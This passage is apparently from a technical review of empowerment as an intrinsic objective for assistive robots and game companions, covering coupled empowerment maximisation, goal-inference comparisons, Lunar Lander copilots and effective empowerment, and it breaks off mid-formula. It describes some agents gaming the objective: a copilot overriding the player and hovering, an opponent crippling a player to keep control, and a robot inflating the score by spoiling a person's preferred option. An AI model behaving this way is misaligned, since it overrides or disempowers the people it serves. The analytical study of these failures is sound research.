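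Either direction of transfer empowerment would keep the two together, but Salge and Polani prefer influence that runs from the person to the robot. They have two reasons:

- **Reliability.** Much of a person's influence on a robot depends on how the robot reacts, and the robot can make its own reactions more consistent. In the opposite direction, the influence depends on how the person reacts. The robot can't optimise that, and Salge and Polani don't think people should have to.
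- **Control.** If one agent has full control over something they share, the other has none. A robot that maximises its influence over what the person perceives may therefore take control away from them.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) also uses transfer empowerment as an incentive, here for learning agents to interact and coordinate.

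The difference between human and transfer empowerment depends on the choice of sensors. If the person and the robot could both perceive everything, the two would be identical. Salge and Polani keep the sensors separate so that a designer can give more weight to human empowerment, because they expect one bit of it to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment.

### Whether one drive could replace all three

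The three drives can conflict. Asimov dealt with this by ranking his laws, but Salge and Polani doubt that a strict ranking would work here. Almost every action changes human empowerment at least slightly, so a robot that used the other two quantities only to break ties would hardly ever use them. A strict ranking also seems wrong in their example of a robot that must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on earth, since the First Law forbids the scratch. A weighted sum of the three quantities could permit it, but then someone has to choose the weights.

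Salge and Polani suggest that a long enough horizon might solve this problem. Losing robots' help and protection for years would reduce people's empowerment over that period much more than the scratch does. A robot that looked this far ahead would also maintain itself so that it could keep helping, and would respond to people because doing so extends their influence. Robot empowerment and transfer empowerment would then be short-term substitutes for human empowerment over a long horizon.

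This is a conjecture, and none of the simulations test it. It is also hard to reconcile with the way a long horizon evens out empowerment, as in the 10 × 10 maze. If a robot looked years ahead, its choices might likewise make little difference to the score, unless they did irreversible damage.

The usual open-loop calculation also misses much of the value of a robot that the person can direct as events unfold. Salge and Polani therefore call for a closed-loop version, and say they have not yet dealt with true multi-agent empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* has since proposed a way to calculate many agents' empowerment together. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could increase its own capacity by changing only its own distribution of actions. But each agent treats the others' actions as noise, so the method cannot account for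 a partner whose reactions extend an agent's influence.

### Coupled empowerment maximisation

The most detailed experiments with these drives come from video games. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, applied them to a companion, a computer-controlled character (or non-player character, NPC) that accompanies the player. Developers usually script companions by hand, and the scripts fail in situations nobody anticipated, which is a particular problem for games that generate their own levels. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a companion that would keep the player alive, offer support without getting in the way, and protect itself so it could go on helping.

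The companion chooses its actions by coupled empowerment maximisation, which means that it maximises a weighted sum of three kinds of empowerment:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(\alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}^{P}\mid s,a\big]+\alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}^{C}\mid s,a\big]+\alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}^{T}\mid s,a\big]\Big).$$

$\mathfrak{E}^{P}$ is the player's empowerment, $\mathfrak{E}^{C}$ is the companion's own, and $\mathfrak{E}^{T}$ is transfer empowerment from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, the direction that Salge and Polani argued against a year later. The weights are $\alpha_P=0.5$, $\alpha_C=0.2$ and $\alpha_T=0.3$, and the horizon is two steps. If transfer empowerment stays the same, the companion will accept a loss of up to 0.4 bits of the player's empowerment for each bit it gains.

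The player, the companion and any enemies take turns. When its turn comes, the companion does the following for each action it could take:

1. It predicts how the enemies will react and calculates the player's empowerment at the start of the player's next turn.
2. It goes through the moves the player could then make, treating them all as equally likely. For each one, it calculates its own empowerment and the transfer empowerment at the start of its next turn.
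3. It averages the results according to their probabilities and adds them up using the weights.

The companion then takes the action with the highest total. The formula doesn't estimate where the player is trying to go, so the companion will do the same thing for two players in the same state, even if one is heading for the exit and the other is exploring. Guckelsberger and colleagues argue that the player's goals still guide the companion, because its choices depend on the player's empowerment, but those goals can influence it only through what the player does next.

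### Four scenarios in a dungeon

The test game is a simple dungeon crawler in which the player moves through rooms and corridors, fights enemies and tries to reach a goal. Characters can move one square, shoot in the direction they are facing or do nothing. Enemies always chase or shoot at the player or the companion, whichever is closer.

**Rescue.** An enemy is about to kill the player, and the companion is facing the enemy. Death would reduce the player's empowerment to zero, so the companion shoots the enemy. It does this for any positive $\alpha_P$, even if the enemy doesn't threaten the companion. The companion could also keep the player's empowerment high by stepping into the line of fire.

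**Corridor.** The player leaves through a narrow corridor. An agent in a corridor one square wide can reach only 5 squares in two steps, so if only position counted, its empowerment would be 2.32 bits, compared with 3.70 in the open. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would therefore stay in the middle of the room. This companion follows the player into the corridor because it can affect the player only from nearby, and the transfer empowerment it keeps by staying close outweighs the loss of its own empowerment.

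A companion on a square directly next to the player blocks moves in that direction, which lowers the player's empowerment. Transfer empowerment still keeps it close, so the companion stands diagonally from the player where it can, and otherwise goes ahead or follows behind.

In the joint threat scenario, two enemies threaten the companion and the player at the same time. If the player has health to spare, the companion dodges first and lets the player take a hit. It then shoots the player's attacker before the next shot can be fatal, and then deals with its own attacker. But if the player has only one health point left, the companion sacrifices itself to save the player.

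The same weights can produce both choices in the joint threat. As a rough example, suppose each kind of empowerment is 3 bits when both characters are healthy, a hit lowers the player's empowerment by 1 bit, and transfer empowerment falls to zero if either character dies.

| Situation | Companion saves itself | Companion saves the player and dies |
|---|---|---|
| The shot would wound the player | $0.5\times2+0.2\times3+0.3\times3=2.5$ | $0.5\times3=1.5$ |
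| The shot would kill the player | $0.2\times3=0.6$ | $0.5\times3=1.5$ |

Salge and Polani defend the companion's decision to save itself when the player would only be wounded. That decision breaks Asimov's ranking, but the player may well prefer losing a little health to losing an ally.

The evidence is qualitative. Guckelsberger and colleagues present maps of the calculated values and videos of the companion's behaviour. They did not measure how often the companion helped, compare it with a scripted one or test it with human players. They found the weights by experimenting with the same scenarios. With the other settings at their defaults, the companion enters the corridor only if $\alpha_T$ is at least 0.3. The scenarios therefore show that one set of weights can produce several kinds of helpful behaviour, but they are not an independent test of those weights. Guckelsberger's doctoral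 thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames* (2020), describes this work and its sequel as "qualitative, observational vignette studies".

### What the repairs assume about the player

The original formula did not produce all of this behaviour. Guckelsberger and colleagues found two problems and made a change to address each.

At first, the companion protected the player only if its horizon was longer than the player's remaining health. In many games, a character with one health point can do everything a healthy character can. When the horizon was two steps, a shot that took the player from five points to four did not affect the companion's calculation, because the player had just as many options afterwards.

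The repair adds noise that grows as health falls. In the clearer notation of a later paper, with $\gamma$ for remaining health divided by maximum health, the new transition probabilities are

$$\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)=\gamma\,p(s'\mid s,a)+(1-\gamma)\,[s'=s],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the state stays the same and 0 otherwise. Each action therefore works with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise does nothing. Take a player in the open who can move in four directions or stay put. Their one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits at full health, 1.53 bits at three quarters, 1 bit at half and 0.5 bits at a quarter. The companion can now detect the effect of a single hit, and it protects the player from injury as well as death.

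This repair gives the player a weakness that isn't in the game's rules. In effect, the designer has built in the assumption that players don't want to lose health. That is usually true, but some players deliberately take a hit to reach the exit sooner, and the companion would treat this as a loss. Guckelsberger and colleagues regard the noise as a shortcut that a longer horizon would make unnecessary, since losing health does bring the player closer to death.

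Another problem was that the companion sometimes treated the player as a threat. It assumed the player was equally likely to make any move, including shooting the companion, so it tended to stay out of the player's line of fire. The "trust" rule removes a player action from the companion's predictions if, with a probability above some threshold $\tau$, the action would reduce the companion's empowerment from a positive value to zero. The companion compares its empowerment immediately before and after the player's move, so the rule doesn't attribute the effects of the enemies' actions to the player.

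The rule assumes that players will not kill their companion, whether on purpose or by accident. Salge and Polani suggest that a real robot could make the same assumption and concentrate on genuine threats, without hedging against human malice or negligence. But negligence can be a genuine threat, and a robot working next to someone with a power tool should probably allow for a careless movement.

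The trust rule also has an effect only when a single move could kill the companion, and it changes only the prediction of what the player will do next. Shooting the companion still counts among the options that make up the player's empowerment. Guckelsberger and colleagues propose making the predicted probability of a move depend on how it changes empowerment, and learning how players behave. In their view, supportive behaviour is impossible without some anticipation of this kind, so the companion needs at least a crude model of the player's intentions towards it, whether or not that counts as a model of the player's goals.

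### Reversing the sign

If $\alpha_P$ is negative, the same formula makes the agent an opponent. *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues, 2016) had already defined the principle for any number of partners, with a plus sign for those an agent supports and a minus sign for those it opposes. Opposition need not be hostile. In one of the paper's examples, a drawing program challenges its human partner by offering only thick brushes. The paper contains no experiments.

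Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, tested an opponent that gave the player's empowerment a negative weight in an extended version of the dungeon game. By default, the opponent gave its own empowerment a weight of 0.5, the player's −0.5 and transfer empowerment 0.1, with a horizon of three steps. With these settings and a ranged weapon, it stayed in its own part of the level and shot the player only when they came in. When its own empowerment had a low weight and the player's had a weight of −1, it chased the player.

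The opponent also used features of each level in ways that nobody had programmed. On a platform surrounded by lava, it at first stood in the player's way. When Guckelsberger and colleagues gave it the ability to push, it pushed the player into the lava and blocked every route back. In a level with remote-controlled turrets, it stood on the triggers that would make them fire at the player.

The opponent behaved most unexpectedly when it could heal the player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but then healed them just enough to keep them alive, leaving them too weak to get back to the platform. A living player gave the opponent something to control, which increased its own empowerment, while the player's empowerment stayed low. When the opponent's own empowerment had a smaller weight, it let the player die.

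This also matters for helpful companions, because they too give positive weight to their own empowerment and to their influence over the player, or transfer empowerment. The positive weight on transfer empowerment keeps a companion close enough to help and an opponent close enough to attack, and the ability to block or shoot the player can count as influence. Only the weight on the player's empowerment determines how the character uses that influence.

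The opponent had no trust rule and treated all the player's moves as equally likely. For instance, when it could fly, it escaped over the lava and assumed the player was as likely to follow it into the lava as to stay on the platform. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest assuming instead that players maximise their own empowerment, and expect that inferring players' goals would work even better.

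### Measuring the effect on a player's score

*A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, a master's thesis at Aalto University advised by Guckelsberger, measured behaviour that the scenarios had only illustrated. It recorded 39,240 runs of a test game on 120 maps, with varying rules. The player was a program using Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. It played alongside characters with three settings of coupled empowerment maximisation.

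With the setting intended to be hostile, the player scored fewer points than with a character that acted at random. Supportive behaviour did not emerge, although changing the weights did affect how often both the player and the other character chose particular actions.

One possible explanation is that hindering is easier than helping. An opponent that removes most of a player's options is likely to remove the ones the player needs, and a dead player can't score. A companion that adds options raises the score only if the player needs one of them, and the companion doesn't know which options those are. A program that plans well may also need less help than a person, so the thesis doesn't rule out that human players would benefit from a companion or enjoy its company. But the thesis's thousands of runs are stronger evidence about whether this kind of companion improves a player's results than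 a few scenarios that the companion's designers also used to tune it.

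## Human empowerment compared with goal inference

Du and colleagues used their grid of heavy blocks to compare an empowerment-based assistant with one that tried to infer the human's goal, a comparison the dungeon experiments did not include. They then ran what was, to their knowledge, the first test of an empowerment-based assistant with real users.

The assistant learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward has two parts:

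$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. The term $R_{\text{original}}$ covers whatever matters regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the relative weight of the person's empowerment. Unlike coupled empowerment maximisation, the formula omits the assistant's own empowerment and transfer empowerment.

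Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C, but a robot that infers goals settles on B by mistake. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening the other two wouldn't increase the person's empowerment, because the person can't fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C. If the person can also stay put, their empowerment is $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits with B and C open, and the same with all four doors open.

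### Boxed in by blocks

On the grid, a simulated person heads straight for a goal and the robot has to clear the way. One version of the robot infers the goal from a list of candidates, while the other ignores goals. The second version simulates 1,000 trajectories, assuming that the person can step onto any free neighbouring square, and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition with randomly placed goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

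| Robot | Person in the centre, four blocks | Person in a corner, two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 1.91 steps | 100%, 4.1 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100%, 2.57 steps | 100%, 4.35 steps |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 55%, 3.3 steps | 92%, 4.51 steps |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50%, 2.27 steps | 90%, 4.35 steps |
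| Empowerment | 100%, 4.8 steps | 100%, 5.24 steps |

The step counts are averages over successful trials only. In the centre, goal inference over every square looks faster than goal inference over two candidates because its average leaves out the half of the trials in which the person never arrived.

With a short and correct list, goal inference is the better method, and in the centre it needs only about half as many steps as empowerment. The failures with the other lists come from a deadlock:

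1. The robot believes in the wrong goal, or is undecided, and pushes a block onto the square the person wants.
2. The person walks up to the block and waits, because they can't move it and have no reason to go anywhere else.
3. Waiting tells the robot nothing new about the goal, so its beliefs don't change and it leaves the block where it is.

Even if the robot's list of possible goals includes every square, the robot can still cover the true goal because it is too uncertain about which square that is.

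On the project's website, Du and colleagues explain that the empowerment robot escapes the deadlock because blocking the person lowers their empowerment. If a single block stands next to someone in open space, pushing it away raises their one-step empowerment from 2 to 2.32 bits, so the robot has an incentive to move it even without inferring that the person wants that square.

The deadlock also depends on how limited the simulated person is. A real person would probably point at the block or complain, and a better inference method might treat the waiting as evidence that something was wrong. It is hard to tell how much this would help because the paper by Du and colleagues doesn't explain exactly how its goal-inference robot updates its beliefs, as one of its published reviews observed. Other researchers have since reused the grid to test different estimates of influence.

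### Variance instead of channel capacity

Du and colleagues use the variance of a spacecraft's end states as a proxy for empowerment, because counting end states doesn't work when position and speed are continuous. The program estimates the variance by simulating several random sequences of actions from the current state, and a wide spread counts as high empowerment. The calculation is fast enough for an assistant to learn while a person is playing.

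For a pendulum, where the true empowerment is known, the proxy had the right general shape. It was highest when the pendulum was upright and low when it had too little energy to swing over the top. On the grid, the robot using the proxy succeeded in 100% of trials in the centre and 99% in the corner, but the average number of steps rose to 6.71 and 8.79 respectively. The proxy's errors occasionally led the robot to cover the goal.

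The proxy assumes that noise is small and about equally strong everywhere. Otherwise, it counts noise as control. Suppose a person on a sheltered path can step one metre left or right, while on an exposed path the wind carries them three metres left or right at random, whatever they do. The proxy would score the exposed path higher.

| Path | Final positions (metres) | Variance | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
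| Sheltered | −1 or 1, as the person chooses | 1 | 1 bit |
| Exposed | −3 or 3, at random | 9 | 0 bits |

An assistant that maximised variance would send the person into the wind. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues suggested a more realistic case, a wheelchair that can take its user over a pedestrian crossing or straight through the traffic. Using the crossing almost always ends with the user on the other side, while jaywalking can end in many ways, so maximising variance favours jaywalking.

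Variance can also give the wrong ranking when there is no noise, because it measures the spread of the outcomes rather than their number. A choice between −3 and 3 gives a variance of 9 and 1 bit of empowerment, while a choice among −2, −1, 1 and 2 gives a variance of 2.5 and 2 bits.

### Landing with a copilot

Du and colleagues used the proxy in Lunar Lander, where the player steers a spacecraft with a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. A program called the copilot shares the controls. It builds on a method that Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine published in 2018, in which the copilot replaces the player's action only if it estimates that the action is worse than the best one by more than a set margin. The copilot earns a reward for landing at the right site. It sees the lander's motion and the player's last 20 actions, but not the site's location.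 One version of the copilot also received a bonus for the variance of the lander's final positions over ten random trajectories.

The first trials used four simulated pilots with different faults. The table gives the percentage of successful landings with the best copilot of each kind. An optimal pilot flying alone landed 58.2% of the time.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
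|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers left and right but never uses the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that made random errors. The ordinary copilot made that pilot slightly worse, perhaps because it had to guess the destination from the pilot's actions, many of which were mistakes.

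Twenty people then took part in a user study. After 25 practice games, each played 50 games with each copilot, in an order that varied between participants, without being told how the two differed. The average landing rate was 33% with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). Participants also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (an average of 6.4 out of 7, against 5.55 for the other copilot), and this difference remained significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

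The results on control were weaker. Participants rated their agreement that they had enough control over the lander at 4.7 on average with the bonus and 3.6 without it. The difference has a p-value of 0.025 before the correction and 0.175 after it. Participants' comments suggest that the gain was uncertain because the empowered copilot left them less control over the side thrusters, although most found it useful that it slowed and steadied the lander. Du and colleagues present the method as a way to preserve people's autonomy, but the study gives better evidence that it improved their landings.

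The study also did not compare empowerment with an assistant that inferred goals well enough not to need it. Both copilots were rewarded for reaching the right site and could see the player's recent actions, and Du and colleagues note that such a copilot will implicitly try to infer the goal. A reviewer of the paper concluded that the empowered copilot already combined goal inference with empowerment. If that is right, as it seems to be, the increase from 17% to 33% measures what empowerment adds to a weak form of goal inference.

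The weight on empowerment also had to be small. Du and colleagues tried values of $c_{\text{emp}}$ from 0.00001 to 10 in simulation and got the best results with 0.001. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing. The same reviewer had asked whether the proxy would have this effect. Close to the landing site, more of the simulated trajectories end in the same place, so the variance falls just as the player is about to succeed. This is an example of a general objection to empowerment, that reaching a goal can mean giving up options. The shared controls probably make the problem worse, because the bonus depends on where the lander could go and not on whether the player or the copilot is flying it.

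### Rewarding an assistant for another agent's choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques took a similar approach in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), but without computing a channel capacity. They call the agent that receives help the leader, and propose three measures of how much choice it has:

- **Discrete choice** is the number of states the leader could be in after $n$ steps.
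- **Entropic choice** is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, $H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t)$.
- **Immediate choice** is the entropy of the leader's next action, $H(\pi_L(a\mid s_t))$.

The assistant estimates the first two by watching the leader, recording how often each state follows each other state, and projecting these frequencies $n$ steps ahead, assuming that the assistant itself stands still. This is feasible only in small worlds, so the larger experiments use immediate choice. A leader that is equally likely to take any of five actions has 2.32 bits of immediate choice. If it takes one action 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other four, it has 0.67 bits.

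Unlike empowerment, all three measures depend on what the leader actually does. They can also fail in ways that empowerment doesn't. Entropic choice counts noise as choice. Immediate choice can be high for a leader that is completely walled in, since the leader may try all five actions equally often when none of them works. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept that the assumptions behind immediate choice can fail in rare situations, but they found no harm from this in their experiments.

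In a small grid, the assistant had to open a door so that the leader could reach an apple, and stay out of a hallway that led to another apple. With a short horizon and a high weight on the leader's future choice, the assistant stood in the hallway's entrance to keep the leader out, because corridors offer few choices. With too short a horizon or too low a weight on the future, it didn't open the door. Suitable settings avoid both failures, but whoever chooses them has to know what good help looks like.

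Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' published code in this grid, at every horizon from 1 to 12. The assistant opened the door at horizons of 2 to 5 and left the hallway free at horizons of 1 and 2, so it did both only at a horizon of 2. At 10, the setting in the original code, it did neither. This casts doubt on how far the perfect scores in the blocks environment would carry over to other layouts. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper had already pointed out that in both of its test environments, being able to reach more states directly improves the chance of reaching the goal.

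The other experiments compared assistants rewarded for how much choice the leader had with assistants that received the leader's own reward, and so in effect knew the leader's goal.

In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader's immediate choice was 55.3% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19.1% with a partner that moved at random, because a leader that has to wait for help has few other useful actions. An assistant trained to raise the leader's immediate choice helped about as well as one trained on the leader's reward.

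In a game of tag, three pursuers chase the leader and three assistants can get in their way.

| Assistants | Times the leader was caught per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 7.55 |
| Acting at random | 7.12 |
| Trained on the leader's reward | 6.94 |
| Trained on the leader's immediate choice | 2.87 |

Surprisingly, the assistants trained directly on the leader's reward did much worse. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because their reward was sparse. They received a penalty only when a pursuer caught the leader, while the other assistants got a signal at every step. If so, the comparison shows that choice is an effective training signal, but not that knowing the goal is a disadvantage. An assistant that knew the goal might well do as well as the others if it planned ahead or trained for longer.

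The two approaches performed more similarly in a task without movement through space. At every step, an assistant received one unit each of three resources and divided them between two consumers, each of which wanted only two of the three. With random allocation, the consumers failed to get a resource they wanted 34% of the time. The rate fell to 8% with the assistant trained on their rewards and to between 7% and 8% with the versions based on choice. This difference was far smaller than the variation between runs.

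These assistants never received the leader's reward, but they did get some information about it. In the foraging game, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated immediate choice from the values that the leader had learned to assign to its actions, and those values reflect what the leader wants. They did this to test the assistant's reward separately from the problem of predicting the leader's behaviour. A real-world assistant would have to learn the leader's policy by observation. They also state that their measures require a rational leader, meaning one whose action frequencies are related to the rewards it expects. Goal inference relies on a similar assumption, noisy rationality.

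### When each approach wins

The results from the grid can be turned into a rough rule for choosing between the two. Suppose the robot considers two candidate goals, the true goal is one of them with probability $p$, and a deadlock costs the person as much as $K$ steps. For a person boxed in at the centre, the expected cost of goal inference is

$$2.57\,p+(1-p)\,(0.55\times3.3+0.45\,K),$$

compared with 4.8 steps for empowerment. If $p=0.9$, goal inference is better as long as a deadlock costs less than about 51 steps. If a deadlock costs the full 1,000 steps of the experiment, goal inference is better only when the list includes the true goal more than 99.5% of the time.

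Which kind of assistant a person should prefer depends largely on how easily they can correct its mistakes. Someone who can tell the robot to move the block loses only a few seconds to a wrong guess, so they should prefer an assistant that infers their goal. There is more reason to accept slower help from an assistant that maximises empowerment if the person can't communicate with the robot or could be injured by a wrong guess. But empowerment helps only where having more options makes the goal easier to reach, as it does in the block task. In the hallway task, an assistant that protects the leader's options over the wrong time horizon can be worse than one that does nothing.

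### Combining the two

Du and colleagues noticed that their two robots fail in complementary ways. Once goal inference has put a block on the true goal, switching to empowerment would remove it. They left the combination to future work, but a simple version would score each action $a$ by

$$\sum_g P(g)\,V(a,g)+c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}\mid a\big],$$

where $P(g)$ is the robot's belief in goal $g$ and $V(a,g)$ is how much the action would help with that goal. In the deadlock, the robot has already cleared the way to the goal it believes in, so nothing more it does changes the first term. Even a small $c$ is then enough to make it push the block away. When the robot does have useful work to do for a likely goal, a small $c$ hardly slows it down.

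A small $c$ would not stop the robot from covering the true goal in the first place, though. Increasing $c$ whenever the robot is unsure of the goal would not reliably fix this, because a robot whose list lacks the true goal can be 95% sure of a wrong one. It would need some other warning sign, such as the person waiting beside a block.

Recent work on assistance has mostly improved goal inference rather than avoiding it. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that detects when a person switches goals partway through a task, and can lead a pedestrian to junctions where their choice of route will help reveal their goal. But it starts with a list of every goal the person might have. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) drops the fixed list, because there could be infinitely many goals. Its robot works out which goals are likely in the current scene, then infers which of them the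 person has. The person's inputs can override the robot's help. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains a network to set how far the robot blends its own control with the person's, based on its beliefs about their goal. This lets the amount of help depend on the robot's uncertainty, but not on whether its list includes the right goal.

The helper in *MindZero* (2026) comes closer to a hybrid. It scores actions by the first term of the formula above, the expected benefit weighted by the probability of each goal, and then follows hand-written rules to yield to the person, keep paths clear and prevent deadlocks. A term for human empowerment could produce some of the same behaviour without a separate rule for each case. Work from 2025 and 2026 still seems to lack an explicit combination of goal inference and empowerment.

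Knowing a person's goals can also help an assistant decide which kinds of influence are worth giving them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. The robot can either connect the person to the goals or give them a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so over three steps the board provides $3\log_2 8=9$ bits of empowerment. With the goals connected, the person can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories and $\log_2 13\approx 3.70$ bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore offers the switches, and the person can't reach any of their goals.

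The robot could avoid this mistake without inferring which goal the person has, because a list of the four possible goals is enough to show that the switches are useless. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses this approach, scoring a situation by how well the person could attain each goal on such a list. The method would still miss any goal that nobody thought to include.

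## Influence under the person's actual behaviour

A robot that maximises empowerment is drawn to the board of useless switches because empowerment counts everything a person could do, including things they would never bother with. One remedy is to give the robot a list of possible goals, and another is to count only the influence the person actually exercises. If a person in the example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ignores the switches and heads straight for one of four equally likely goals, they exercise 0 bits of influence when the robot offers them the switches and 2 bits when it connects them to the goals, so this measure ranks the two options correctly.

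Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained assistants to maximise a measure of this kind, which they call effective empowerment. It is easier to learn from experience than a channel capacity is, so they could move from small grids to a video game that the assistant sees as images.

### Dropping the maximum

Effective empowerment is the mutual information between what a person does now and the state of the world some time later, given how the person and the assistant really behave. Let $a^H_t$ be the person's action at time $t$ and $s^+$ the state $K$ steps later. The number $K$ is random: after each step, the count goes on with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stops. If $\gamma=0.9$, the later state is one step ahead in 10% of cases, two steps ahead in 9%, and ten steps ahead on average. The full quantity adds up the information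 over time, with discounting:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The person's policy $\pi_H$ and the robot's policy $\pi_R$ determine the actions and the states that follow. The sum gives the robot a reason to act now so that the person has influence later.

Unlike the $n$-step capacity, effective empowerment covers one action at a time and assumes that the person chooses it for their own reasons, then behaves as usual. It also gives near futures more weight than distant ones instead of using a sharp horizon.

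A practical reason for using actual behaviour is that an assistant watching someone collects many examples of what they do, but none of what they would do under the action distribution that attains the capacity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a similar quantity "on-policy empowerment", while *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses "empowerment" throughout to mean the effective kind.

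### A predictable person scores zero

Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, so

$$I(a^H;s^+\mid s)=H(a^H\mid s)-H(a^H\mid s^+,s)\;\le\; H(a^H\mid s).$$

A person's effective empowerment in a given state is therefore at most the uncertainty about their next action. Someone who goes west nine times in ten gets at most 0.47 bits from that choice. Someone who always goes west gets 0 bits, whether the way is clear or blocked. A robot that maximises effective empowerment gains nothing from clearing that person's path, unless it leads somewhere their behaviour varies.

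Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the information that a person's behaviour generates into a part that reflects the person's goal and a part that comes from randomness in how they pursue it. If a person pursues each goal in a fixed way, the second part is zero, and their influence equals the amount that an observer could learn about their goal by watching what happens. That amount is at most 2 bits with four possible goals, and zero if the person always has the same goal. An assistant can learn from this score only if it sees people with different goals, or people who behave somewhat randomly.

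Still, the two measures often agree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random situations in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and wanted one of them. The capacity was 0.585 bits on average, and purposeful behaviour generated 0.497 bits. But in comparisons of 50 situations at a time, the same situation scored highest on both measures only 57.8% of the time. This was a favourable test, because every outcome was something the person might want.

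The dependence on behaviour also lets a robot raise the score without helping. Take a noisily rational person with $\beta=1$ who has two doors to choose from, one worth 2.2 to them and the other worth 0. They choose the better door nine times in ten, which gives 0.47 bits. If the robot spoils what is behind the better door, the person has no reason to prefer either, so they choose evenly and the score rises to 1 bit. The capacity is 1 bit in both cases. (Myers and colleagues do prove a link between effective empowerment and reward, but it averages over goals spread evenly across all states.)

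Swapping outcomes does not change the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals that gives people what they ask for 90% of the time and otherwise fails. If someone rewires it so that each request produces the other goal, and people keep making the same requests, their behaviour still scores 0.9 bits, although they never get what they want. Real people would probably notice and adapt, at least if the interface is simple.

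### An average, not a maximum

Myers and colleagues explain effective empowerment geometrically. Each action open to the person leads to a probability distribution over future states, drawn as a point. Together the points mark out a region, which is larger for a more empowered person. The distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$. Myers and colleagues state that the mutual information equals the divergence between the person's average future and the furthest future that any action leads to.

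In general this isn't true. Mutual information is the average of these divergences, weighted by how often the person takes each action. Take the person who can go west or east, with both sides clear:

| How often the person goes west | Divergence for west | Divergence for east | Average (mutual information) | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times in 10 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits | 3.32 bits |

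The average divergence equals the largest only if every action the person uses leads to futures equally far from the average future, and no unused action leads further away. A distribution of actions attains the channel capacity exactly when this condition holds. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine, Myers and colleagues, 2026) defines effective empowerment as an average divergence. Its proof that the average equals the largest divergence covers only the maximised quantity, called potential empowerment.

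The error doesn't affect the training method, which estimates the average, but it changes what we should expect from the method. A robot that enlarges the range of futures within a person's reach is maximising capacity. A robot that maximises effective empowerment might do that too, or it might only change how evenly the person uses the existing range.

### Learning the score from experience

To reward the robot, a program needs to estimate how much more likely a future state $s^+$ became because of what the person did:

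$$\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s,a^R)},$$

where $a^R$ is the robot's action. Estimating either probability directly is very hard when the state is an image of a busy kitchen. Myers and colleagues use contrastive learning instead, in which neural networks learn to match situations with the futures that really followed them. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), trains three networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers:

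- $\phi(s,a^R,a^H)$ represents the situation, including the person's action.
- $\phi'(s,a^R)$ represents the situation without the person's action.
- $\psi(s^+)$ represents a future state.

Training uses batches of $N$ situations, each with a future that followed it. The inner product of two representations serves as a score for how well a situation and a future fit together. If $x_i$ is the representation of situation $i$ and $y_j$ that of future $j$, the networks learn to maximise

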